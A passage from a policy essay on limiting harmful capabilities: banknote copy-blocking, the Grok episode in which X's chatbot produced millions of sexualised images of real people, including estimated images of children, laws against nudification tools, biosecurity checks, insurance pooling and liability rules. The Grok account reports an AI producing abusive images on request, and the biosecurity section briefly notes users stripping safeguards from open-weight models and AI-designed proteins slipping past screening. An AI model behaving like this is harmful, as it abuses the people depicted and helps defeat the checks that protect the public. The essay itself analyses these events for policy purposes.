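The central banks' group describes counterfeiting levels as low but gives no rate, though some of its members do. The Bank of Canada counted 470 fakes per million notes in circulation in 2004, and fewer than 50 by 2010. Copiers had been blocking the copying of banknotes for years before the 2004 peak, so that older detection can't explain the fall. The watermark system arrived in 2004 and may have helped, but notes with a holographic stripe, training for shopkeepers and more police work arrived that year too, and nobody has separated their effects. In the euro area, the rate was 18 per million in 2024.

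People who accept counterfeit notes bear the remaining losses, because nobody reimburses them, as CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. This is hard on small shops, but it gives cashiers a reason to check the notes they take.

### Tools that undress people in photographs

On 31 December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Decoder traces the trend to Elon Musk, X's owner, sharing a picture of himself in a bikini that he had made with Grok. In nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

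The estimate for children comes from a small count. In a sample of 20,000 images, an AI-assisted check found 101 that probably showed sexualised children. Scaling that to all 4.6 million images gives about 23,000. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH also didn't look at users' prompts. Its totals therefore mix altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who don't exist.

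X and its AI developer, xAI, first limited image editing to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ), which in Engadget's view only made it a "premium feature". Five days later X restricted the use of the tool to undress real people. At the Times' rate of 200,000 images a day, those five days could have added another million images, though the paywall presumably slowed the rate. Both counts cover the initial burst, so neither measures how much the restrictions reduced the number of images.

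British law on intimate deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) has shifted its focus from the harm towards the tool. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share one without consent, and a 2025 Act made it a crime to create one, according to Lawtons' *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*. These offences help only if police can find the culprit. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in several Grok cases police couldn't identify suspects, obtain data from X or pursue people overseas.

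A company that sells a tool is usually easier to find. Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for generating intimate images of a person, with a maximum sentence of three years. A thing qualifies if a reasonable person would consider it to be for that use. It can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which seems broad enough to include a model's weights. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, so a general image model with good safeguards should be lawful. A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly after finding out. A separate offence covers models optimised to create child sexual abuse material.

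The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains that companies may not market AI systems that are built to make such images or that lack reasonable safety measures against them. The ban also covers those who use a system to make them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). National authorities have to enforce the ban, and 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for doing so (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026).

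The AI Act, which contains the ban, exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a person who makes an image at home faces only national criminal law. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited systems, as a marked-up text of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke shows. Before the final text, AlgorithmWatch (2026), which campaigns on automated systems, warned that a ban could restrict open-source AI too much. It wanted the ban to cover only systems whose suppliers neither build in adequate safeguards nor act on misuse. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through the wrong process. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another AI rule, since its existing platform law should already have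 helped to prevent the scandal.

In the United States, the main federal duty falls on platforms. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image and its copies, whether the image is real or a deepfake. A request needs a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a good-faith statement that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to complain. The law protects platforms from liability for mistaken removals made in good faith, so they have a reason to remove images before checking them, even when the images are lawful. The UK's 2026 Act also sets a 48-hour duty and lets the government create a shared "do not share" list, which UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026)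 describes as a way for platforms to recognise known images instantly.

Minnesota banned the tools, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), a critic of Grok, still thinks the lawsuit is a good one because the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

Tool bans and removal duties cover different situations.

| Situation | Ban on the tool | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|
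| A popular app undresses people on request | Can prevent the image | Acts only after somebody reports it |
| Someone runs an open-weight model at home | Has little effect once they have the model | Applies if they post the image on a platform |
| Pupils send an image from phone to phone | Helps if they needed an app to make it | Has little effect |
| Other users repost the image | Has no effect | Requires the platform to remove copies |

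Removal works badly at the scale of the Grok case. Grok was posting about 400,000 sexualised images of women every 48 hours, which is the time a platform has to act on one report. A list of known images doesn't solve this, because it only catches copies and each newly generated image is different. Removal also depends on victims knowing that an image exists. Some do know, since hundreds of under-18s have reported sexual imagery of themselves as faked or manipulated, according to *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to get child abuse imagery offline.

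A tool ban is weak against image models that people run on their home computers, where no company can refuse a request. Capable models have been available to download since 2022. In 2025 Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, almost all women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. A new law can still make further variants harder to find. Civitai, a site that hosted many of the variants, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is now questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how undressing apps reach users through their platforms.

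There is no good evidence yet on how many images any of these laws has prevented. The EU ban is days old, and the Home Office published its guidance to police on the UK tool offence only in October. Tool bans will probably work best against people who act on impulse and use whatever app is at hand. These people could account for a large share of the harm, since Grok's users needed only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt to make an image.

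### Biological weapons and two separate checks

No institution could compensate the victims of a deliberately caused pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a deliberate pandemic cost as much, lowering its yearly chance by one in a million would be worth $16 million a year, before counting deaths elsewhere. That benefit can justify a filter that blocks many honest questions.

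It is less certain how much AI models help an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But laboratory work also takes manual skill. The research group Active Site gave novices laboratory tasks and found that those with mid-2025 models were not significantly more likely to complete them than those with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since, so this is weak evidence that current ones wouldn't help novices.

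Developers respond with refusals, filters that check conversations for dangerous biology, and vetted access for scientists. Users can remove these safeguards from open-weight models, but developers of those models can instead leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

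DNA suppliers, which make custom sequences for laboratories, provide a separate check. Those that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members commit to screening, says its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

Screening DNA orders applies whether the customer planned the work with a closed model, an open one, a textbook or a colleague. It is also a narrower task than filtering a model's use, because the supplier has a specific sequence to compare. But a supplier knows little about a project beyond the order, and screening can't stop a plan that doesn't involve ordering DNA. A model's safeguards can interrupt such a plan when someone asks the model for advice, but they can't stop a person who already has the knowledge or gets it from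 a model without safeguards.

Suppose 100 people seriously attempt an attack, model safeguards stop half of them, and screening stops 80% of the rest, leaving ten. But the 50 who got past the safeguards are probably more skilled than average, so screening might stop only 60% of them, leaving 20. Two checks are still better than one, but multiplying their separate failure rates overstates how many attackers they stop together.

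AI can also weaken the second check. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that protein-design models could produce variants of dangerous proteins that some screening software missed. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to function. The rules on screening are weaker than the software. A 2024 US framework told recipients of federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace it by August, and they missed the deadline. Voluntary screening is hard to extend to the remaining suppliers because a company that screens bears the cost and may lose customers to one that doesn't.

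### Testing the four conditions

| Condition | Banknotes | Sexual images of real people | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes for copiers, less so for software | No, because of open-weight models and small apps | Partly, for leading models and for DNA |
| Little legitimate use | Yes | Yes without consent, but a model can't see consent | No for virology in general, yes for some sequences |
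| Output does the harm itself | No, someone has to spend the note | Largely | No, an attacker still needs a laboratory |
| Losses nobody can repair | No, losses are small and financial | Often | Yes |

None of the cases meets all four conditions. The banknote limit is the most durable, and it meets only the first two, so a limit can work without the others. A limit is enforceable when there are few suppliers, and it inconveniences few people when what it blocks has little legitimate use. The other two conditions matter more for deciding whether a limit is worth imposing. A cashier or a DNA supplier has time to stop someone who still has to spend the note or build the weapon. A sexual image can humiliate its subject as soon as one classmate sees it, so the main place to prevent that harm is the tool. Irreparable losses justify a limit that some people get around or that inconveniences many,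 but they don't make the limit harder to get around.

The second condition must also require that the tool can recognise the harmful case. An image model can't do that when the harm depends on consent. Tools can recognise banknotes because central banks mark them. DNA suppliers similarly have databases of dangerous sequences, though the Microsoft result shows that evading a database is easier than removing a mark from the artwork. For sexual images, the only usable rule for a developer is to refuse to undress any real person.

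The first condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the few suppliers can be at any step the harm depends on, not just the companies that make the AI. Many people can now run an image model at home, but an undressing app still needs customers, and most of them find it through a few app stores and advertising networks and pay through a few card companies. Likewise, a biological model may spread to thousands of laboratories while most of them still buy their DNA from the same suppliers. A government that has lost control of a model can still look for such a step, and should secure it while there are few suppliers.

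## Insurance pools when risk becomes predictable

Blocking copiers from copying banknotes affects few honest users, but many people have good uses for an accurate prediction of risk. A patient can use an estimate of their cancer risk to start screening early, and an insurer can use the same estimate to set a price. That estimate can also undermine an insurance pool, because its members need to join before they know who will claim.

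### A pool with two kinds of member

Take a pool of 100 people, each of whom might lose $100,000 this year. Half have a 1% chance of the loss and half have a 9% chance. A fair premium, meaning one that just covers expected claims, is the chance of the loss times its size. That is $1,000 for a low-risk member and $9,000 for a high-risk one. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, everyone faces a 5% chance as far as anyone knows, and the fair premium is $5,000. (These figures leave out the insurer's costs and profit.)

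People will pay more than the fair premium to avoid a large loss. How much more depends on their wealth and their caution. Suppose each member has $200,000 and logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which losing a given share of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. A member with a chance p of the loss will then pay up to

maximum premium = $200,000 × (1 − 0.5^p)

This comes to $6,813 for a member who knows only the 5% average, so at $5,000 all 100 members buy.

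If insurers learn each member's risk, competition pushes the premiums to $1,000 for low-risk members and $9,000 for high-risk ones. Everyone still buys, since a high-risk member will pay up to $12,095, and the pool still collects $500,000 in total. But before the results came out, each member had an even chance of being high-risk or low-risk, and the $5,000 premium also protected them against turning out to be high-risk. Over 30 years, a high-risk member now pays $240,000 more than a low-risk one. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971 how accurate, free information can lower everyone's expected welfare if it arrives before they have insured. If the prediction were perfect, five members would learn that they were about to lose $100,000, and no insurer would cover them for less than that.

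The timing matters because someone who had bought a long policy at a fixed price before the test would keep it. In 1994 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that people insure themselves against a bad genetic result before they take the test.

If instead only the customers know their risks, all 50 low-risk members leave the pool, because each values full cover at no more than $1,382 and the price is $5,000. The insurer is left with 50 high-risk members and has to charge $9,000. This is adverse selection, in which people who know they are high-risk buy insurance and low-risk people leave, raising the price. George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. With many levels of risk, each price rise can drive out the healthiest remaining members, in a process economists call a death spiral.

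Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that insurers can still sell some cover to the low-risk group by offering two policies. One covers the whole loss for $9,000. The other charges the low-risk rate but covers so little that high-risk members prefer the first. For the members described here, the limited policy can pay only about $21,000 of the $100,000 loss. Low-risk members would buy cover for the rest at a fair price, but no insurer can sell it to them without attracting high-risk members too.

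### The same pool under three policies

A government could limit capability by banning the test. If nobody can take the test, everyone pays $5,000 and has full cover. The ban's cost lies outside the insurance market, in losses that treatment could have prevented. Suppose a $500 treatment cuts a high-risk member's chance of the loss from 9% to 5%. Testing and treating the 50 high-risk members would save an average of $3,500 each, so the ban costs the pool $175,000 a year. The government would also have to stop people from buying the test abroad or running their genetic data through a free program at home.

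A use rule can instead leave the test on sale but bar insurers from using the results. Its success depends on how many members take the test. If 10% do, five low-risk members leave and the premium rises only to $5,211. If half do, the premium rises to $6,333. Once about 62% have taken the test, the premium exceeds $6,813, the most an untested member will pay. Untested members then also leave, and the premium jumps to $9,000.

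| Situation | Low-risk members | High-risk members |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the risks | Pay $5,000 | Pay $5,000 |
| Insurers know and may use the risks | Pay $1,000 | Pay $9,000 |
| Insurers barred, 10% of members tested | Tested ones leave, the rest pay $5,211 | Pay $5,211 |
| Insurers barred, half of members tested | Tested ones leave, the rest pay $6,333 | Pay $6,333 |
| Insurers barred, all members tested | Cannot get full cover at a price they accept | Pay $9,000 |
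| Compulsory pool with one price | Pay $5,000 | Pay $5,000 |

When everyone has taken the test, the use rule helps nobody. High-risk members pay $9,000, as they would without the rule, and low-risk members lose the full cover they could have bought for $1,000.

An institutional reform can hold the premium at $5,000 however much anyone knows about individual risks, but it needs several parts. Community rating makes insurers charge everyone in a group the same or nearly the same premium. Compulsory membership stops low-risk members from leaving. If several insurers compete, the law also has to remove their incentive to pick low-risk customers. An insurer that signs up only low-risk members collects $5,000 from each and expects to pay out $1,000, so it might advertise in gyms and make its policies awkward for the chronically ill. To remove this incentive, a regulator can take $4,000 per low-risk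 member from that insurer and give $4,000 per high-risk member to whichever insurer covers them. Each insurer then has exactly enough to cover its own customers' expected claims.

The regulator has to estimate each member's risk to set those transfers, and it can use the same kind of prediction that threatened the pool. Insurers will have a reason to record their customers as sicker than they are. The reform also forces every low-risk member to pay $4,000 more than their expected loss, including those poorer than the high-risk members they subsidise.

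Community rating alone doesn't stop insurers from sorting customers by offering a menu of policies. Braouezec and Cagnol (2023) conclude in *Theoretical Foundations of Community Rating by a Private Monopolist Insurer* that pure community rating requires the regulator to limit a monopoly insurer to a single contract. In practice, governments usually specify what a policy must cover and allow a few levels of cover.

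### Genetic scores and critical illness insurance

Nobody yet knows how a real insurance market behaves when most customers have an accurate prediction that insurers can't use. The best available estimate for genetics is in *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024, updated May 2026), which uses genetic and health records from nearly 500,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database.

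The predictor is a polygenic index, a score that adds up the small effects of a million or more genetic variants on the risk of a common disease. Consumer testing companies already sell assessments based on these scores, often for less than $150. The market is critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a doctor diagnoses a listed disease and has as many as 100 million customers worldwide.

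Their simplest case is close to the example above. A man buys a policy at 35 that pays $100,000 if he is diagnosed with prostate cancer by 65. The insurer knows his family history and other non-genetic facts, and puts him in a standard class with other men whose estimated risk, based on those facts, is between 0.75 and 1.25 times the average. They all pay the same price, and their average risk is 5.2%. With a future genetic score of modest accuracy, a man at the 5th percentile of this class would learn that his risk was 0.4%, and a man at the 95th that his was 16.5%. With a highly accurate score, the figures would be close to zero and 31.4%.

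To measure selection, Azevedo and colleagues use the implicit tax, which comes from Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*. It is the extra that a customer with risk r would have to pay, relative to their own fair price, if they shared a pool with everyone at least as risky as they are:

implicit tax = [m / (1 − m)] ÷ [r / (1 − r)] − 1

Here m is the average risk of everyone in that pool. For a low-risk member of the example pool, r is 1% and m is 5%, so the tax is 421%, which few people would accept. The summary figure for a market is the lowest tax faced by anyone up to the 80th percentile of risk. A high figure means insurers would struggle to serve anyone except the riskiest fifth.

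Hendren studied long-term care, disability and life insurance in the United States, where insurers refuse some applicants. Applicants' private knowledge of their own health was enough to explain these refusals. The implicit tax from this private knowledge was 7–35% in the segments that insurers served and 43–83% in the segments they refused. Azevedo and colleagues compare their results with those ranges.

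| What customers know | Prostate cancer only | Six diseases, men | Six diseases, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-genetic facts | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Today's genetic score as well | 60% | 31% | 27% |
| Future score, low estimate | 87% | 54% | 46% |
| Future score, high estimate | 427% | 244% | 146% |

Real policies bundle many diseases, so the columns for six diseases are more realistic. Bundling helps because someone with a high risk of one disease often has an ordinary risk of the others. With today's scores, the bundled policies stay within the range of working markets, but with future scores they fall in or above the range of abandoned markets.

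These results assume that every customer takes the test and acts on the score. When Azevedo and colleagues assume that only 10% do, they find little selection, however accurate the score is. At 50%, selection in the bundled policies is just below the range seen in abandoned markets on the low estimate and within it on the high one. Few people have had their scores calculated, so these findings are consistent with the present state of the business, which is growing and shows no sign of distress.

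The future scores are also projections. The low estimate assumes scores will eventually capture all the variation that geneticists can attribute to common variants, and the high one assumes they will match the heritability found in twin studies. The paper gives no date for either. Its sample includes only people of European ancestry, because good scores for other groups don't exist yet. The comparison also applies thresholds from three American markets to a different product. As a check, the paper also simulates supply and demand for a policy covering heart conditions, using American data. The share of people who buy falls from 30% to 21.4% with today's scores and to zero with either future score, although other models could give different answers, according to the paper.

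People act on this kind of knowledge. In research that Azevedo and colleagues cite, carriers of the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease were five times as likely as others to own long-term care insurance. Huntington's is so rare that an insurer can absorb the cost. A risk score for heart disease or cancer is a bigger problem because it gives nearly everyone a reason to buy more or less cover.

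### Laws against using genetic results

Most rich countries have chosen a use rule for genetics, mainly for medical reasons. In 1987, British life insurers began asking applicants whether they had ever taken an HIV test. Dixon, Horton and colleagues (2024), in *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom*, recall the fear that people would avoid the test to protect their insurance and unknowingly pass on the virus. They also cite evidence that some people at risk of genetic disease refuse testing for fear of discrimination by insurers. A use rule that persuades such people to take a test may save lives even if it raises premiums a little.

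The United States bars health insurers from using genetic information but generally lets life insurers use it. Under Britain's voluntary code between the government and the insurers' trade body, insurers may not require anyone to take a genetic test. They may consider a predictive result only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. They may still ask about family history, which Dixon and colleagues describe as an indirect genetic test.

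The code depends on separating tests that diagnose an existing illness, which insurers may consider, from tests that predict a future one. That distinction is getting harder to draw as doctors sequence more of the genome and find variants they weren't looking for. Polygenic scores don't fit either category well. For some diseases, even a high score can mean only a small increase in risk, which gives customers little to act on. Women in the top 5% of genetic risk for ovarian cancer have a lifetime risk of 2.1%, compared with 1.6% for the average woman.

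Australia has gone further. Since 8 October 2026, a life insurer there commits an offence if it asks for a customer's genetic test results or uses them against the customer. The ban also covers results from the customer's relatives. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog, explains that an insurer can face both a criminal penalty and a civil one of up to 5,000 penalty units, or more than A$1.6 million. Insurers may still consider a disease that a doctor has diagnosed. According to the Australian Treasury's *Legislation passed to ban the use of adverse genetic testing results* (2026), the government banned the practice so that fear about insurance would not discourage people from getting tested.

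The Australian law replaces a 2019 industry moratorium that a Monash University report had found inadequate. The moratorium still let insurers ask for genetic test results when a customer wanted more than A$500,000 of death cover or A$200,000 of critical illness cover. Those limits left some people exposed to discrimination, but they also stopped people from buying very large policies without disclosing a bad result. The new law removes the limits. Britain's £500,000 threshold still prevents such purchases, but only for Huntington's disease.

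The law could also weaken the pool by letting customers volunteer a good result, which the insurer may use if doing so doesn't disadvantage them. This helps a woman whose mother had a hereditary cancer and who has tested negative for the variant. But if healthy people routinely show good scores to get a discount, the customers who show nothing will be riskier on average, and insurers can raise the standard price without looking at any bad results. In the example pool, the low-risk members would again pay $1,000 and the rest $9,000.

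It is too early to see any of these effects in Australian premiums. The findings of Azevedo and colleagues suggest that the ban should cost insurers little at first, because take-up of testing is still low. The law requires a review after five years, which is sensible because the ban's cost depends on how many people take a test.

### What European insurers used instead of sex

A use rule also has to account for substitutes for the forbidden fact. In March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums on new policies from 21 December 2012. The ruling's best-known effect was on car insurance for young drivers, where women had paid much less because they had fewer serious crashes.

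Insurers could still price by occupation, type of car, mileage and driving behaviour, all of which differ between men and women on average. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British quotes before and after the change. Quotes for young drivers in mostly male occupations rose relative to quotes for those in mostly female ones, as would be expected if insurers used occupation as a proxy for sex. Telematics policies, which record how a person drives, also spread among young drivers. According to the price comparison site Confused.com, British men paid on average £27 a year more than women in 2012 and £101 more in 2016.

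That comparison doesn't show that insurers evaded the ruling. Men drive more miles in more powerful cars, which raises their premiums whatever the insurer intends. An insurer that measures driving directly may also be fairer to a careful young man than one that charges him more because he is male. The ruling did not make men and women pay the same, but it stopped insurers from charging two people different prices when they differed only in sex, which was the legal wrong at issue.

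The car insurance market didn't unravel, because the law requires drivers to buy insurance. A young woman whose premium rose could look for a cheaper insurer, but she couldn't leave the pool without giving up driving.

AI makes such rules harder to enforce. Blier-Wong (2026) explains in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that insurers can now turn a photograph or a claim note into a long list of numbers and feed it to a pricing model. A photograph taken to assess a roof may also show expensive cars in the drive, and the wording of a note may reveal someone's first language. The forbidden information can therefore remain in the data after the insurer deletes the column that recorded it. An auditor can test whether the numbers predict a person's sex or ethnicity, but if the test finds no link, a better model might still find one.

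### Pools that people can leave and pools that they can't

New York tried community rating without requiring people to buy insurance. From April 1993, health insurers there had to accept every applicant for an individual policy and charge everyone in an area the same price, regardless of age or health. Healthy people could wait until they fell ill to buy a policy. The number of people with comprehensive individual policies fell from 128,000 in 2001 to about 31,000 by 2010 and about 17,000 by 2013. By then the state had 2.6 million uninsured people, and such a policy often cost $1,000 a month or more in New York City.

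The law probably wasn't the only cause. New York introduced cheaper subsidised plans around the same time, which drew some healthy people out of the individual market. The small-employer market, which came under the same law, held up better. Workers join a company plan because of their job, so the healthy ones are less likely to drop out. The economists Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo compared this market with those in neighbouring states and found no death spiral, though many people moved to plans with a restricted choice of doctors.

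The Affordable Care Act (ACA), the US health reform of 2010, included most of what New York had left out. From 2014, insurers across the country had to accept all applicants. They could charge older customers up to three times as much as younger ones, but could not set prices by health. People who went without insurance paid a penalty, and people on low and middle incomes received subsidies. Insurers with healthier customers paid into a scheme that compensated insurers with sicker ones. In New York City, the cheapest individual policies for 2014 cost about $308 a month.

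Congress cut the penalty to zero starting in 2019, which gives some idea of how much each part contributed. The market didn't collapse, and sign-ups through the public marketplaces fell only slightly, from about 11.8 million for 2018 to 11.4 million for 2019. Subsidies explain much of this. They limit what most buyers pay to a share of their income, so when premiums rise, the government bears most of the increase. Buyers without a subsidy had to pay the full increase, and their number fell by about 45% between 2016 and 2019, mostly after premiums rose steeply in 2017 and 2018. After Congress increased the subsidies in 2021, sign-ups doubled, from 12 million that year to 24 million in 2025.

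Subsidies can therefore keep healthy people in an insurance pool, as a mandate can. Subsidies are less coercive, but they shift the cost to taxpayers, and a later Congress can withdraw them.

Britain's Flood Re, a reinsurer that began work in 2016, protects a pool more cheaply by taking on only one risk, flooding. As flood maps improved, insurers could price the danger to individual streets, and people in the most exposed homes struggled to find cover. A household now buys an ordinary home policy, and its insurer can pass the flood part to Flood Re for a fixed price based on the home's council tax band, not its flood risk. A levy on all home insurers, initially £180 million a year, or roughly £10 a policy, pays for the difference.

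Before the scheme, only 9% of households that had already claimed for a flood could get quotes from two or more insurers. By late 2017, nearly all could get quotes from at least five. Insurers kept their maps and models, and can still use them to decide which homes to pass on to the scheme. No household has to join, but the levy is too small to make people drop home insurance, and mortgage lenders usually require buildings cover.

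The subsidy weakens the incentive to live somewhere drier. Flood Re therefore excludes homes built since 2009, so developers can't count on it when they build on a flood plain, and it is due to close in 2039. Since 2022 it has also let insurers offer up to £10,000 beyond the cost of repairs for measures such as flood doors. Because homeowners everywhere bear the levy, some owners of modest homes on hills help pay to insure expensive homes by rivers.

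### The case for charging people for their own risk

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, revived this debate in July 2026. Several of the firms and groups consulted feared that personalised pricing would erode pooling and make cover less affordable for high-risk customers. Mills reports this as their concern and doesn't estimate the size of any effect, but says that firms will need to distinguish accurate pricing by risk from unfair discrimination.

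Adam Pichon, an executive at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells data to insurers, replied that AI would change insurance less than this suggests. Garlick reports in *Can AI really weaken traditional risk pooling?* that Pichon argues a large share of claims will always be random and insurers lack the data to divide customers very finely. He is correct about the randomness, and insurance against the random part will survive, but that doesn't answer the worry about affordability. In the example pool, high-risk members pay a $9,000 premium even though 91% of them will make no claim in a given year.

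The better argument for individual pricing is that somebody pays for every cross-subsidy. In the example, low-risk members save $4,000 a year when insurers charge them for their own risk. If they can't afford $5,000, accurate pricing lets them buy insurance they would otherwise go without. Better prediction can also let insurers cover people they used to refuse. Blier-Wong gives the example of a model that finds well-defended homes in a district that insurers had considered uninsurable. The same model may find badly defended homes in a district where everyone had cover, and those households can face higher premiums even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

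Individual pricing also rewards people for reducing their risk. Suppose a $2,000 roof repair would cut a homeowner's annual chance of a $100,000 loss from 9% to 5%. If her premium is based on her own risk, the repair saves her $4,000 a year. In a community-rated pool of 100, that saving is spread over everyone, so her premium falls by only $40. There is some evidence that drivers respond to such incentives. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American insurer's voluntary monitoring programme and found that drivers became about 30% safer while they were being monitored. That estimate excludes the effect of safer drivers being more likely to sign up.

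This argument is strong for roofs and driving but weak for genes, which nobody can change. That suggests a rule that lets insurers base premiums on what people do but not on what they can't change. The ACA does something similar, allowing a surcharge of up to 50% for tobacco users but none for people with asthma. The line can be hard to draw, because living by a river is a choice for a buyer with money but much less of one for an elderly owner who can't sell.

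An insurer can also use a prediction to prevent the loss instead of pricing it. It might warn the homeowner about her roof, or offer a customer with a high genetic risk earlier screening. *Risk Design* (Chan, 2026) models how competition affects such services. A health plan with an excellent programme for preventing heart attacks appeals most to people who are likely to have one. Even if the programme pays for itself, the plan may end up with customers whose claims exceed their premiums. Competing insurers then have to weaken their prevention, stop selling separate plans to different risk groups, or subsidise the high-risk customers who join.

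Chan finds that the problem arises only when high-risk customers value the prevention more than others do. A service that cuts claims without attracting riskier customers, such as a leak detector that every household values equally, doesn't cause it. More generous cover can increase prevention, because an insurer that pays more of each claim saves more when a claim is prevented. Where the problem does arise, and customers can't buy the missing services themselves, there is more illness or damage overall.

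This is another reason for the transfers between insurers described earlier. If a plan receives $4,000 for each high-risk member, it can afford to run the best heart programme in the market and advertise it to the people who need it. But the transfer has to depend on the member's risk when they joined. If it falls as soon as the programme makes them healthier, the insurer loses the money it would have earned by preventing a heart attack.

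## Liability rules and who pays for AI-enabled losses

A liability rule moves a loss from the person who suffered it to someone else, ideally someone who could have prevented it, whereas an insurance pool spreads the loss over many people. A bank that has to refund customers who fall for scams has a reason to stop payments to scammers, and it can choose how. Such a rule doesn't need to name any technology, so legislators don't have to rewrite it when criminals switch to a better tool.

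### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, accident prevention and running the legal system. This doesn't require preventing every accident, because some cost more to prevent than the harm they do. Calabresi wanted the law to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents.

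Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of causing a stranger a £1,000 loss, and a £30 precaution would halve that chance, cutting the expected loss from £100 to £50. If the victim bears the loss, the firm gains nothing by taking the precaution. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Spending £30 then saves it £50 in expected payments, so it takes the precaution.

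A firm with assets of only £400 can't pay more than that in damages. The precaution would cut its expected payment by £20, from £40 to £20, but costs £30, so the firm doesn't take it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. With these figures, strict liability makes a firm take the precaution only if its assets exceed £600.

The same thing happens when victims can't trace the harm to the firm. If only half of them can, a rich firm saves only £25 by taking care, so it doesn't. A court could restore the incentive by doubling the damages to £2,000 when a victim succeeds, but this works only if the firm has £2,000 to pay.

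Under a fault-based rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. The firm with £400 can avoid its entire expected payment of £40 by spending £30 on precautions, so it takes care after all.

| Rule | Saving from care, firm with £1,000 | Saving from care, firm with £400 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | £0 | £0 |
| Strict liability | £50 | £20 |
| Strict liability, half of victims can trace the harm | £25 | £10 |
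| Fault-based liability | £100 | £40 |

The precaution costs £30 in every case. The fault-based rule looks best in the table, but it works only if a court can tell that a careful firm would have bought the precaution. For a new technology, there may be no agreed standard of care. Under strict liability, the firm decides whether the precaution is worth buying.

Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about their risks and how to reduce them. It also tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise firms that never hurt anyone. Regulation has the advantage when firms couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Many activities have some features that favor liability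 and others that favor regulation, so Shavell thought societies should often use both.

### Factory accidents and workers' compensation

Around 1900, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove that the employer was negligent to win compensation. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker was also careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had known the danger when taking the job. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer, investigated 526 deaths at work in and around Pittsburgh in the year to June 1907. More than half of the families of the married men who died received $100 or less from the employer, roughly the cost of a funeral. Because employers paid so little of the loss, they had little financial reason to prevent accidents.

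Between 1911 and 1920, more than 40 states replaced this system with workers' compensation. Employers now had to pay workers for nearly every injury on the job, whoever was at fault, and the payments typically covered up to two-thirds of lost wages. In return, workers gave up the right to sue. The laws didn't ban any machines, and employers could respond by fitting guards, training workers or slowing the line.

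In *A Prelude to the Welfare State* (2000), economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor describe the change. Injured workers and their families received much more than before, and more reliably. But non-union workers paid for a good part of the increase themselves, because wages in coal mining and lumber fell after the laws passed. Fishback and Kantor argue that many workers still gained, since private accident insurance had been hard to buy.

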